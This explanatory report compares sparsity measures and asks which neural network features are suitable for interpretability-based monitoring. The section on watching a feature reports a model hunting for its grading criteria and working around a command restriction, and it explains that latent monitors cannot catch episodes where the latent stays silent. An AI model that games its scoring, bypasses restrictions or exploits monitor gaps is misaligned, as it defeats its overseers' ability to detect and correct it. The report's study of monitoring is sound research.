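# How the choice of sparsity measure changes conclusions about which neural network features can be monitored

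## What does it mean to monitor a feature, and why would sparsity matter?

A sparsity measure is a formula that scores how concentrated activity is in a neural network, whether the network is a brain or a computer program. Neuroscientists devised several such formulas to describe nerve cells that respond to only a few images or sounds. Machine-learning researchers now apply these formulas, and some of their own, to the internal units of language and vision models, partly because sparse units look like natural candidates for monitoring. If a unit becomes active exactly when a model is writing in French, or deceiving its user, anyone watching that unit can check on the model without trusting its output. But the measures disagree about which units are sparse. No published study appears to have scored one set of units on all the measures and also tested how well each unit works as a monitor,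 so we have to infer from partial evidence how the choice of measure affects conclusions about monitoring.

### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, on each input, and the activations of one layer form a vector $h$ with $m$ entries. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a new vector at every token.

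Reading neurons one at a time often fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. There, "features" are properties such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Other papers use the word for the unit that is supposed to track such a property. We need to separate the two to ask whether a unit does track a property, so here a *feature* is a unit that one can read, and a *concept* is a property of the input that the feature may or may not track. Superposition then means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Neurons could also respond to several unrelated things without superposition, if a network stored a few concepts along perfectly separate directions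 that didn't line up with its neurons.

In the basic picture, each concept has a direction in the layer's space, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision model one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The first two activation vectors added up to roughly the third, and photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result.

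When concepts outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of the others. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two concepts stored in a single number. Each concept is present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability $p$, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. To read the first concept, keep $h$ if it is positive and otherwise return zero; to read the second, do the same with $-h$. Both readings are right unless the two concepts occur together, in which case they cancel and both look absent. The quality of the reading, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, is

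$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is about 0.99 when $p$ is 1%, 0.57 when $p$ is 30%, and zero when $p$ is 50%. So concepts can share space with almost no loss only if they are rare. Sparsity here is a fact about the world, namely that most concepts are absent from most inputs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sharing. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Its encoder computes

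$$z = \sigma(Uh + b),$$

where $U$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ sets negative values (or, in some designs, everything below a threshold) to zero. The entries of $z$ are the latents, and there are usually far more of them than entries in $h$. The decoder rebuilds the original vector,

$$\hat{h} = Dz + c,$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. In the classic version, training minimises

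$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, so every active latent adds to the loss and training drives most latents to zero. The columns of $D$ have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to match, without making the latents sparser. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to reconstruction error. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used this loss with $\lambda = 0.001$ for a dictionary of 256 latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations it reconstructed. Shi and colleagues cite a much larger dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, of which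 roughly 12 million ever fire.

The loss penalizes reconstruction error and large latent activations. It has no term for whether a latent matches a concept a person would recognise, so researchers have to check this after training.

### The activation matrix

Run a model on many inputs, record every feature on each, and the result is a table with one row per input and one column per feature. Here is an invented one, with five inputs and four features:

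| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news report | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| French recipe | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| English recipe | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Python function | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| English letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

All the sparsity measures are computed from this matrix. Some are computed down a column and measure how concentrated one feature's activity is on a few inputs, which neuroscientists call lifetime sparseness. Others are computed along a row and measure how concentrated the activity on one input is in a few features, which they call population sparseness. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes sparsity as the idea that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time, which is a statement about rows, whereas someone watching Feature 1 for French text is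 looking at a column.

### Watching a feature

Monitoring a feature means watching its activation to infer whether a concept is present. This requires only that the activation be reliably associated with the concept, so it can work even when the network makes little or no use of the feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which single neurons detected French text in language models of different sizes. Deleting one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

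Anthropic described its feature monitoring in detail in the April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company first identified SAE latents for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (gaming the score on a task instead of doing the task) by comparing pairs of texts chosen to differ in the concept. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters where a latent had activated for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceptive fictional character. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

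In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired as the model worked around a restriction on running commands. Both were real catches. Reviewers can also discard false alarms, but they won't see an episode in which the latent stays at zero unless something else flags it, so the procedure can't correct misses on its own.

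Reading single latents is not the only way to monitor a model. By September 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was checking the model's internals with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two language models, one that turns an activation vector into a written description and another that turns the description back into a vector. The descriptions are much more detailed than a latent's label, though Anthropic had warned in April that such readouts may include made-up details. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) instead uses probes, small classifiers that read activations, trained to detect only reward hacking.

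Researchers disagree about whether SAE latents are better classifier inputs than raw activations, according to the review of earlier work in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026). The paper's own monitor uses 1,500 latents from ten layers to label the topic of each token. Versions that used raw activations matched it only when they were several times larger. We can conclude little from this about single latents, because a classifier can combine many mediocre ones into a good signal. A single latent provides one labeled number that takes little compute and is easy to set a threshold on.

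(The word "monitorability" has another use. The same September system card applies it to how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is a property of text and a different matter from the readability of a feature.)

### Three tests of monitorability

A feature that is fit for monitoring should pass three tests.

A feature detects a concept perfectly if it fires when, and only when, the concept is present. Measuring how close it comes requires inputs labelled for the concept and a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature fires, and the F1 score combines the two.

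A feature can be described if words can capture what it responds to. A person or a language model looks at inputs that activate the feature and writes an explanation. A second reader, who sees only the explanation, predicts where the feature will fire on new inputs, and the score is how well those predictions match the feature's actual activations. Klindt and colleagues point out that the field relies on scores like this because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a network to compare against, so researchers have to use interpretability as a proxy for correctness.

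The remaining test is whether the feature recurs when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start. The usual method looks for each latent's closest match in the new dictionary, by the angle between their directions or the correlation between their activations. Bricken matched a latent for Arabic script from one training run to its nearest counterpart in another, then correlated both their activations and their effects on the model's predictions. Recurrence matters because updating the model usually means training a new dictionary, and a label or threshold is useless if its latent is missing from that dictionary. Recurrence is also some evidence that the latent reflects the model and not an accident of one training run.

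A latent can do well on one test and badly on another. The label "French recipes" perfectly describes a latent that fires on French recipes and nothing else, but as a monitor for French text, that latent misses every news report. In a related failure called absorption, a latent with a broad and mostly accurate label stays off on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. A latent can also detect a concept well when its label describes it badly. If a latent fires strongly on French and weakly on half of all other text, it detects French well with a high threshold, but the explanation "French" will poorly predict whether it is active at all.

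Recurrence can also vary independently of the other two. Representing any direction along which activations vary a lot helps reduce reconstruction error, whatever the direction means, so a latent for it can recur across training runs even if nobody can say what it tracks. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Korznikov and co-workers, who trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, but two of them with different starting points would have little in common.

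### Why rarity should help

The argument for sparse features is that if a feature is usually off, you should learn something about the input when it fires. Feature 3 in the table is on for only one input, so when it fires you know which input you have. Feature 4 is on for every input, so seeing it on doesn't help you tell them apart.

This can be made exact. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $b$ of inputs and a feature fires on a fraction $r$, its firing rate. The inputs where both happen can't be more than the smaller of the two fractions, so

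$$\text{precision} \le \frac{b}{r}, \qquad \text{recall} \le \frac{r}{b}.$$

If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, a feature that fires on half of all inputs can have a precision of at most 2%, so at least 98% of its alarms would be false. A feature that fires on 1% of inputs could have perfect precision and recall, but one that fires on 0.1% would miss at least nine in ten of the concept's appearances. Greater sparsity therefore raises the maximum precision until the firing rate matches the concept's frequency, and beyond that point it only lowers the maximum recall. These are upper limits, because a feature with the ideal firing rate may still fire on the wrong inputs.

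Thresholds complicate the argument further. A monitor can ignore a feature's weak activations, so even a feature that fires often can raise alerts rarely. Anthropic's percentile rule did something like this. It made each latent flag about 1% of calibration transcripts, whatever its firing rate, so the important difference between latents was which transcripts they flagged. Under such a rule, the shape of the upper tail of activations matters more than the number of nonzero activations, and different sparsity measures capture these two properties.

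Some older evidence suggests that sparse codes are easier for people to read. Klindt and colleagues collect studies of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software, that used a word-intrusion task. Annotators see words that score high on one dimension of the embedding, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. In one study they succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary embeddings and 71% with sparse versions of them. In another, precision rose from about 46% to 92%. Both studies compare a whole sparse code with a dense one, so they don't show whether the sparser latents within a single dictionary are the better ones to monitor. The SAE loss doesn't guarantee that they are, because its penalty is computed for one input at a time, along a row of the matrix, while a monitor depends on one latent's values across many inputs, which form a column.

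## What does each sparsity measure compute?

Every sparsity measure takes a list of numbers and returns one score. Here the list $x_1, \dots, x_n$ contains one feature's activations on $n$ inputs, which form a column of the activation matrix, though the same formulas work on a row. All the values are zero or positive, like the latents of a standard SAE, until the discussion of negative activations below.

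### Counting nonzero activations

The simplest measure is a count. The L0 of a list is the number of entries that aren't zero:

$$\lVert x \rVert_0 = \#\{i : x_i \neq 0\}.$$

The name L0 comes from the family of $L_p$ norms, which measure the size of a list by adding up $|x_i|^p$ and taking the $p$-th root. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, $|x_i|^p$ approaches 1 for every nonzero entry, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero entries. L0 runs from 0 to $n$, and a low value means a sparse list. Machine-learning researchers usually report the average number of latents active per input. For a single feature, the corresponding number is the firing rate, $r = \lVert x \rVert_0 / n$. In the earlier table of five inputs, the French news report has an L0 of 2 and Feature 1 has a firing rate of 40%.

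$L_0$ counts nonzero activations and ignores their size, so an activation of 0.001 adds as much as an activation of 50. This also makes $L_0$ awkward for training. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that its derivative contains no information, since a small change in a nonzero entry doesn't change the count. The $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, is the usual substitute, which is why it appears in the classic SAE loss.

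### Treves–Rolls and Hoyer

Neuroscientists needed a measure for cells that fire at many different rates. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, studied how many firing patterns a network of neurons can store and later recall from a partial cue. In the simplest models of such a memory each neuron is either on or off, and sparseness is just the fraction that are on. For graded firing rates, the corresponding quantity is the squared mean over the mean square:

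$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If all the nonzero entries are equal, $a$ is the fraction of entries that are nonzero. If the nonzero entries differ, $a$ gives more weight to the large ones, and $na$ is an effective number of active inputs. Treves and Rolls found that as $a$ falls towards zero, the number of patterns a network can store per synapse grows in proportion to $1/(a \ln(1/a))$.

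A low $a$ means a sparse list, which is easy to get backwards. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), turned the scale round and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}.$$

In this report, "Treves–Rolls score" means $S$, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every input and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Papers define the score differently. For example, *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* leaves out the division by $1 - 1/n$, which makes little difference with its 2,000 images. In recordings from 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques watching movies that imitated natural viewing, the average score was 0.41 when the movie covered only the patch of the visual field that drives the neuron, and 0.62 when the movie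 was four times as wide.

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* writes the score in a different way, as the variance of the responses divided by their mean square, with the same correction for $n$. The two forms are equal, because the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean. Rearranging gives

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (s/\bar{x})^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $s$ the standard deviation. So for a given $n$, the Treves–Rolls score depends only on how large a feature's variation is compared with its average.

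Hoyer sparsity comes from a different field. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), worked on a technique that splits a table of data into parts that add up to it, and wanted to be able to set how sparse those parts would be. The measure compares the $L_1$ norm with the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

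The Hoyer measure $H$ is 1 only when a single entry is nonzero and 0 only when all entries have the same size. For Feature 1 in the table, with activations 4.1, 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, the $L_1$ norm is 7.9 and the $L_2$ norm is 5.59. Their ratio is 1.41, so $H = (2.24 - 1.41)/(2.24 - 1) = 0.67$. The Treves–Rolls score for the same column is 0.75.

The two scores look like rival measurements, but they contain the same information. For nonnegative activations, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is $n$ times the mean and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of $n$ times the mean square, so their ratio is $\sqrt{n}\sqrt{a}$. Substituting this into Hoyer's formula gives

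$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(1 - \sqrt{a})}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

For a fixed $n$, both $H$ and $S$ rise whenever $a$ falls, so they always rank a set of single features in the same order. Reporting both therefore does not check one against the other.

The two measures can rank averages differently, because the square root changes the spacing between scores. Suppose one small dictionary has two latents with $a = 0.25$, and another has one latent with $a = 0.01$ and one with $a = 0.51$. Over many inputs, the average Treves–Rolls scores are 0.75 and 0.74, so the first dictionary looks slightly sparser. The average Hoyer scores are 0.50 and 0.59, so the second looks clearly sparser. Averaging Hoyer scores over columns is common practice, as in *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026).

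That paper also remarks that Hoyer's metric arguably measures skewness (how far a distribution leans to one side) rather than sparsity. This is partly right, because the skewness of nonnegative activations can't be smaller than $s/\bar{x} - \bar{x}/s$, so any feature with $a$ below one half must have its long tail on the high side. But a feature with a long tail on the high side can still have a low Hoyer score, because adding a positive constant to every activation lowers the score, sometimes to almost zero, without changing the skewness.

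### Excess kurtosis and the Gini index

Excess kurtosis is a general statistic for the weight of a distribution's tails:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{s^4} - 3.$$

The fourth power in kurtosis makes values far from the mean dominate the sum. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a score of zero. The lowest possible score is −2, and there is no fixed upper limit. Vinje and Gallant, who also used kurtosis, explain that theorists adopted it as an index of sparseness because moderate responses become rarer in a sparser code, while small and large ones become more common. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) defines sparseness as excess kurtosis.

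Unlike the other measures, kurtosis subtracts the mean first. It therefore measures distance from the feature's average activation, in either direction, and zero has no special role.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population shares its wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{x_{(k)}}{\lVert x \rVert_1}\left(\frac{n - k + \frac{1}{2}}{n}\right).$$

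Equivalently, $G$ is the average absolute difference between the feature's activations on two randomly chosen inputs, divided by twice the mean activation. It is 0 when all activations are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when only one is nonzero. For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, $G$ is $1 - r$.

Gini and Hoyer usually rank features in the same order, but they can disagree. For example, one feature might be on at a fixed strength for 45% of inputs, while another has activations that follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1). The on/off feature has a higher Gini score than the lognormal one (0.55 against 0.52) but a lower Hoyer score (0.33 against 0.39). Hoyer squares the activations, which gives the lognormal feature's few very large ones more influence.

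### Four features that the measures rank differently

The larger disagreements involve L0 and kurtosis. Consider four invented features, each measured on a very large number of inputs:

| Feature | Activation | Firing rate | Treves–Rolls | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 95 |
| B | 0 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 95 |
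| C | A plus a constant 0.5 | 100% | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 95 |
| D | Exponentially distributed | 100% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6 |

A, B and C each split the inputs into two groups, 1% and 99%, with no values in between. If the 1% are exactly the inputs that contain some concept, each of the three can detect that concept perfectly with a suitable threshold. For C, any threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 works.

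D has no such gap. Its activations become steadily rarer as they get larger, so no natural point separates "off" from "on". A threshold at 4.6 times the mean would flag the top 1% of inputs, but many inputs would lie close to it on either side. If a small update to the model made all of D's activations 10% larger, the same threshold would flag about 1.5% of inputs. The same change to A, B or C would not alter which inputs are flagged if the threshold were in the middle of the gap.

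Yet Hoyer, Treves–Rolls and Gini all place D far above B and C. B scores low because it is nearly always on. C scores low because its constant raises the mean without adding variation, which makes it less sparse by all three measures. A researcher who kept only features with a Hoyer score over 0.2 would keep D, which has no gap, and discard B and C, which are perfect detectors.

Kurtosis gives A, B and C the same score. For any feature with just two values, its excess kurtosis is

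$$K = \frac{1}{r(1-r)} - 6,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of inputs with the higher value. Swapping $r$ and $1 - r$ changes nothing, so rare firing and rare silence are indistinguishable. This can matter in practice. A monitor like Anthropic's, which flags a latent's highest activations, would catch A's rare events and miss B's, because B's rare events are its lowest activations. Rare silence isn't necessarily meaningless, though. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that have both preferred features, which drive them up, and "anti-preferred" ones at the other end of their range. A monitor for such a cell would need two thresholds.

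Kurtosis is high when a feature has rare extreme values, and it rises steeply as those values get rarer. An on/off feature scores 5 at a firing rate of 10%, 95 at 1% and 995 at 0.1%, so the average kurtosis of a dictionary mostly reflects its rarest latents. Kurtosis ranks the three features with gaps highest in this table, but it doesn't measure the gap. A feature that is on for exactly half of all inputs has just as clean a gap and an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible score. The lognormal feature from the Gini example has no gap and scores 111, above A.

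### What counts as zero, how many inputs, and which sign

The scores also depend on choices that papers often mention only in an appendix.

One is the threshold for "nonzero". An SAE's encoder produces exact zeros, so its active latents are easy to count. Active neurons are harder to count because many language models use smooth activation functions that almost never return exactly zero, and biological recordings contain noise. Hurley and Rickard call L0 "completely inappropriate" for noisy data. Researchers usually count activations above some small cut-off $\varepsilon$ instead, but the result can depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. C's firing rate is 100% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 1% with a cut-off of 0.6. Published cut-offs vary widely. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, counts a neuron as active above $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-7}$.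 Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, show results for a cut-off of 1 on simulated firing rates. They also tried other cut-offs and checked the trend against the Treves–Rolls score, which needs no cut-off.

Even when inactive latents are exactly zero, weak activations can make the firing rate disagree with the other measures. Suppose latent A fires at strength 1 on 10% of inputs, while latent B fires at strength 10 on 1% of inputs and at strength 0.1 on another 19%. Latent B is denser by firing rate (20% against 10%) but sparser by Hoyer (0.88 against 0.68). *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* notes that the same disagreement occurs across populations of units. If a few units respond strongly and many respond weakly, a Treves–Rolls-type score is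 near its maximum even though few units are inactive. Hoyer is more useful for a monitor whose threshold screens out the weak activations, while the firing rate is more useful for predicting from a label whether the latent is active at all.

Kurtosis is the measure most affected by the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs, the largest possible excess kurtosis is about $n - 5$, which a feature reaches when it fires on only one of them. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* measures kurtosis, Gini and Hoyer for the units of a vision network on 79 test images, so no unit could have a kurtosis above 74. If we measured feature A on 79 random inputs, it would not fire in 45% of such samples. Its kurtosis would be 74 if it fired once and about 34 if it fired twice, while its Hoyer score would only fall from 1 to 0.95. Lehky and colleagues explain that small samples don't allow an accurate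 estimate of the tails, and in their monkey recordings the measured kurtosis fell from 2.2 with 66 neurons to −0.7 with ten.

When a latent never fires in the sample, Hoyer, Treves–Rolls, Gini and kurtosis all require dividing zero by zero, and only the firing rate has a value. If software drops these latents, the average covers only those that fired at least once. If it gives them a score of zero instead, the average counts them as the densest possible, even though they may be the rarest in the dictionary.

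Hoyer and Treves–Rolls stop being equivalent when some activations are negative, because only Hoyer's formula takes absolute values. The Treves–Rolls formula doesn't need them for neurons, whose firing rates can't be negative. A feature whose activations form a bell curve around zero is far from sparse, and its Hoyer score is 0.20. But its mean activation is zero, so $a$ is zero and its Treves–Rolls score is 1, the same as for a feature that fires on a single input. Taking absolute values before computing $a$ restores the equivalence and lowers the Treves–Rolls score to 0.36.

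Taking absolute values discards the sign of each activation. A feature that is +1 on French text and −1 on Python code gets the same score as one that is +1 on both, even though a monitor could use only the first to distinguish French from Python. Another option is to set negative values to zero before measuring, as many networks do internally. This raises the Hoyer score of the bell-curve feature from 0.20 to 0.44. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* measures its first layer before and after this step, which separates the sparsity the step creates from the sparsity already there. Subtracting a baseline can change the score even more. For example, subtracting 0.5 from every activation of C turns it into A and raises the Hoyer score from 0.019 to 0.90.

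### Do axioms for sparsity help a monitor?

Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen sparsity measures against six rules that any good measure should obey. Economists first proposed four of these rules for measuring inequality of wealth. The table gives each rule in plain words and shows which measures satisfy it. The kurtosis column comes from the formula for excess kurtosis above, not from Hurley and Rickard's results, because they tested a version of kurtosis that doesn't subtract the mean.

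| Rule | What it requires | L0 | Excess kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some activation from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
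| Cloning | Joining the list to a copy of itself changes nothing | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | Once one entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | Adding zeros raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only Gini satisfies all six rules. Hoyer fails only the cloning rule, which Hurley and Rickard concede is debatable for some applications. They say Hoyer is as good as Gini if the number of entries is fixed.

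Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood rule because making a list more equal can raise its score. The list 0, 0, 1, 1 has an excess kurtosis of −2. Moving 0.4 from one of the ones to one of the zeros gives 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.1. Kurtosis also fails the Babies rule, because adding silent inputs to feature B until it is silent half the time lowers its excess kurtosis from 95 to −2.

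The case against Hoyer is weak. Copying a list changes its score only through the correction for $n$. A feature that fires on one of 100 inputs scores 1, and the same feature on 100 copies of those inputs scores 0.91. Copying a list of 10,000 inputs until it has a million changes the score by less than 1%. The quantity $a$ doesn't change at all. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) proposes a competing set of axioms in which Gini fails the cloning rule. Its version of Gini is Hurley and Rickard's multiplied by $n/(n+1)$, a difference of one part in 10,000 for a list of 10,000 entries. One family of measures satisfies all the paper's axioms, and it includes $-\sqrt{a}$, which ranks lists of equal length exactly as Hoyer and Treves–Rolls do. So whether Gini or Hoyer looks better depends on details of normalisation that barely affect the scores of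 a feature measured on a large sample.

It is less clear that these rules matter for monitoring. Scaling is harmless, since a threshold can scale with the activations. Cloning is useful for comparing scores from samples of different sizes. But Rising Tide requires a measure to penalise C for its constant, which does no harm because we can raise the threshold by 0.5. The Bill Gates rule lets a single extreme activation raise a feature's score, although one input is little evidence of how the feature behaves on the rest. And the Babies rule makes a French-text latent count as sparser each time we add a Python function to the test set, even though the latent gets no better at detecting French.

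A more basic problem is that all of these measures ignore which inputs have the high activations, and a monitor's value depends entirely on that. Hurley and Rickard assume that reordering a list leaves its sparsity unchanged, which is reasonable for wealth, where the aim is to measure inequality regardless of who is rich. Feature 1 in the earlier table fires only on the two French texts. If those two activations moved to the Python function and the English letter, every score in this section would stay the same, but the feature's recall for French would drop from 100% to zero.

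## Why can a code be sparse per input but not per feature?

Three activation matrices can each have 100 inputs, 100 features and exactly 100 ones, with zeros elsewhere, but differ in where the ones are. In the first, each input activates only the feature with the same number, so the ones lie on the diagonal. In the second, feature 1 is active on every input and the other 99 features are never active. In the third, all 100 features are active on input 1 and none are active on any other input.

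| | Each input has its own feature | One feature is always on | All features fire on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean firing rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Treves–Rolls score of each row with any activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treves–Rolls score of each column with any activity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Information from all features together | 6.64 bits | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Information from the best single feature | 0.08 bits | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |

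The last two rows measure how much information the features provide about which of the 100 equally likely inputs is present. Identifying the input takes 6.64 bits, and only the first matrix provides that much. The always-on feature provides no information. When all features fire on one input, a monitor can recognise that input, but any one feature is enough to do so, and the other 99 add no information.

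Someone who watches a single feature can't tell the first matrix from the third, because every column in both contains exactly one 1. The two matrices differ in how many inputs the other features respond to. The third matrix is the second with its rows and columns swapped, so its per-input and per-feature Treves–Rolls scores are swapped too.

### Mean L0 is the sum of the firing rates

The matching averages in the table are no coincidence. Let $x_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on input $i$, with $n$ inputs and $m$ features. We can count the nonzero entries row by row or column by column, and the total is the same:

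$$\text{mean } L_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[x_{ij}\neq 0] = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_{ij}\neq 0]\right) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $r_j$ is the firing rate of feature $j$. Dividing by the number of features, $m$, shows that the mean firing rate is the mean L0 divided by $m$. This holds for any matrix, regardless of how the features depend on one another.

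If a dictionary has 16,000 latents and a mean L0 of 64, its mean firing rate is 0.4%. That is true whether every latent fires on 0.4% of inputs or 64 latents fire on every input and the rest never fire. Because the firing rates sum to 64, at most 640 latents can fire on more than 10% of inputs, and at most 71 can fire on more than 90%. Real dictionaries vary a lot within such limits. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02–0.04% of a dictionary's latents fired on over 90% of inputs, but in one dictionary 10.18% did.

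The same double counting applies to the $L_1$ penalty in the classic SAE loss. Over the training data, one latent that fires at strength 1 on every input adds the same total penalty as 100 latents that each fire at strength 1 on 1% of inputs. The penalty limits total activity, but how that activity is divided among latents depends on the reconstruction error.

No such identity links the row and column averages of Hoyer, Treves–Rolls or kurtosis scores. These scores depend on how values compare with others in the same row or column, so a large activation can stand out in its row but be ordinary in its column.

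### Dispersal

The second matrix differs from the other two in dispersal, or how evenly activity is spread over the features. The term appears in work on sparse filtering, an algorithm from 2011 that learns features by shaping the activation matrix directly. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) lists three properties that the algorithm is designed to produce: population sparsity, lifetime sparsity and high dispersal. The less the overall activation varies between features, the higher the dispersal. The first and third matrices have perfect dispersal, and the second has the worst possible for its amount of activity.

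For on/off features, equal firing rates and a low L0 guarantee that every feature is rare, because each firing rate then equals the mean L0 divided by $m$. The guarantee fails with graded activations. Sparse filtering requires only that features have similar mean squared activations, and a feature that is always on at strength 0.1 has the same mean square as one that fires at strength 1 on 1% of inputs. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) objects to the definition for this reason and sets a stricter target, in which features are only on or off, exactly one is on for each input, and each is on for the same number of inputs. If there are as many features as inputs, the only codes that meet this target are the first matrix and reorderings of it.

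That target would be a poor one for a monitor. A good detector fires about as often as its concept appears, and some concepts are much more common than others. If 10% of a model's inputs are in French and 0.1% mention lighthouses, a good French feature must fire about 100 times as often as a good lighthouse feature. Dispersal is more useful as a diagnostic, since very low dispersal is a sign that a few features account for most of the activity.

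### Two meanings of "sparse" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often treated lifetime and population sparseness as interchangeable. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, cite several papers that did so and credit Willmore and Tolhurst with explaining in 2001 why the two should be distinguished.

Willmore and Tolhurst measured the population sparseness of several model codes for visual information using kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls score and a count of inactive units. These three measures agreed closely, but none was correlated with the units' lifetime kurtosis. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one place and angle, as many cells in the visual cortex do, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. The most population-sparse codes came from principal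 components analysis (PCA), which describes data along a few directions of greatest variation. This is probably because the first few PCA filters give large outputs, positive or negative, on nearly every image, while the rest stay close to zero. PCA codes therefore resemble the matrix with one feature that is always on.

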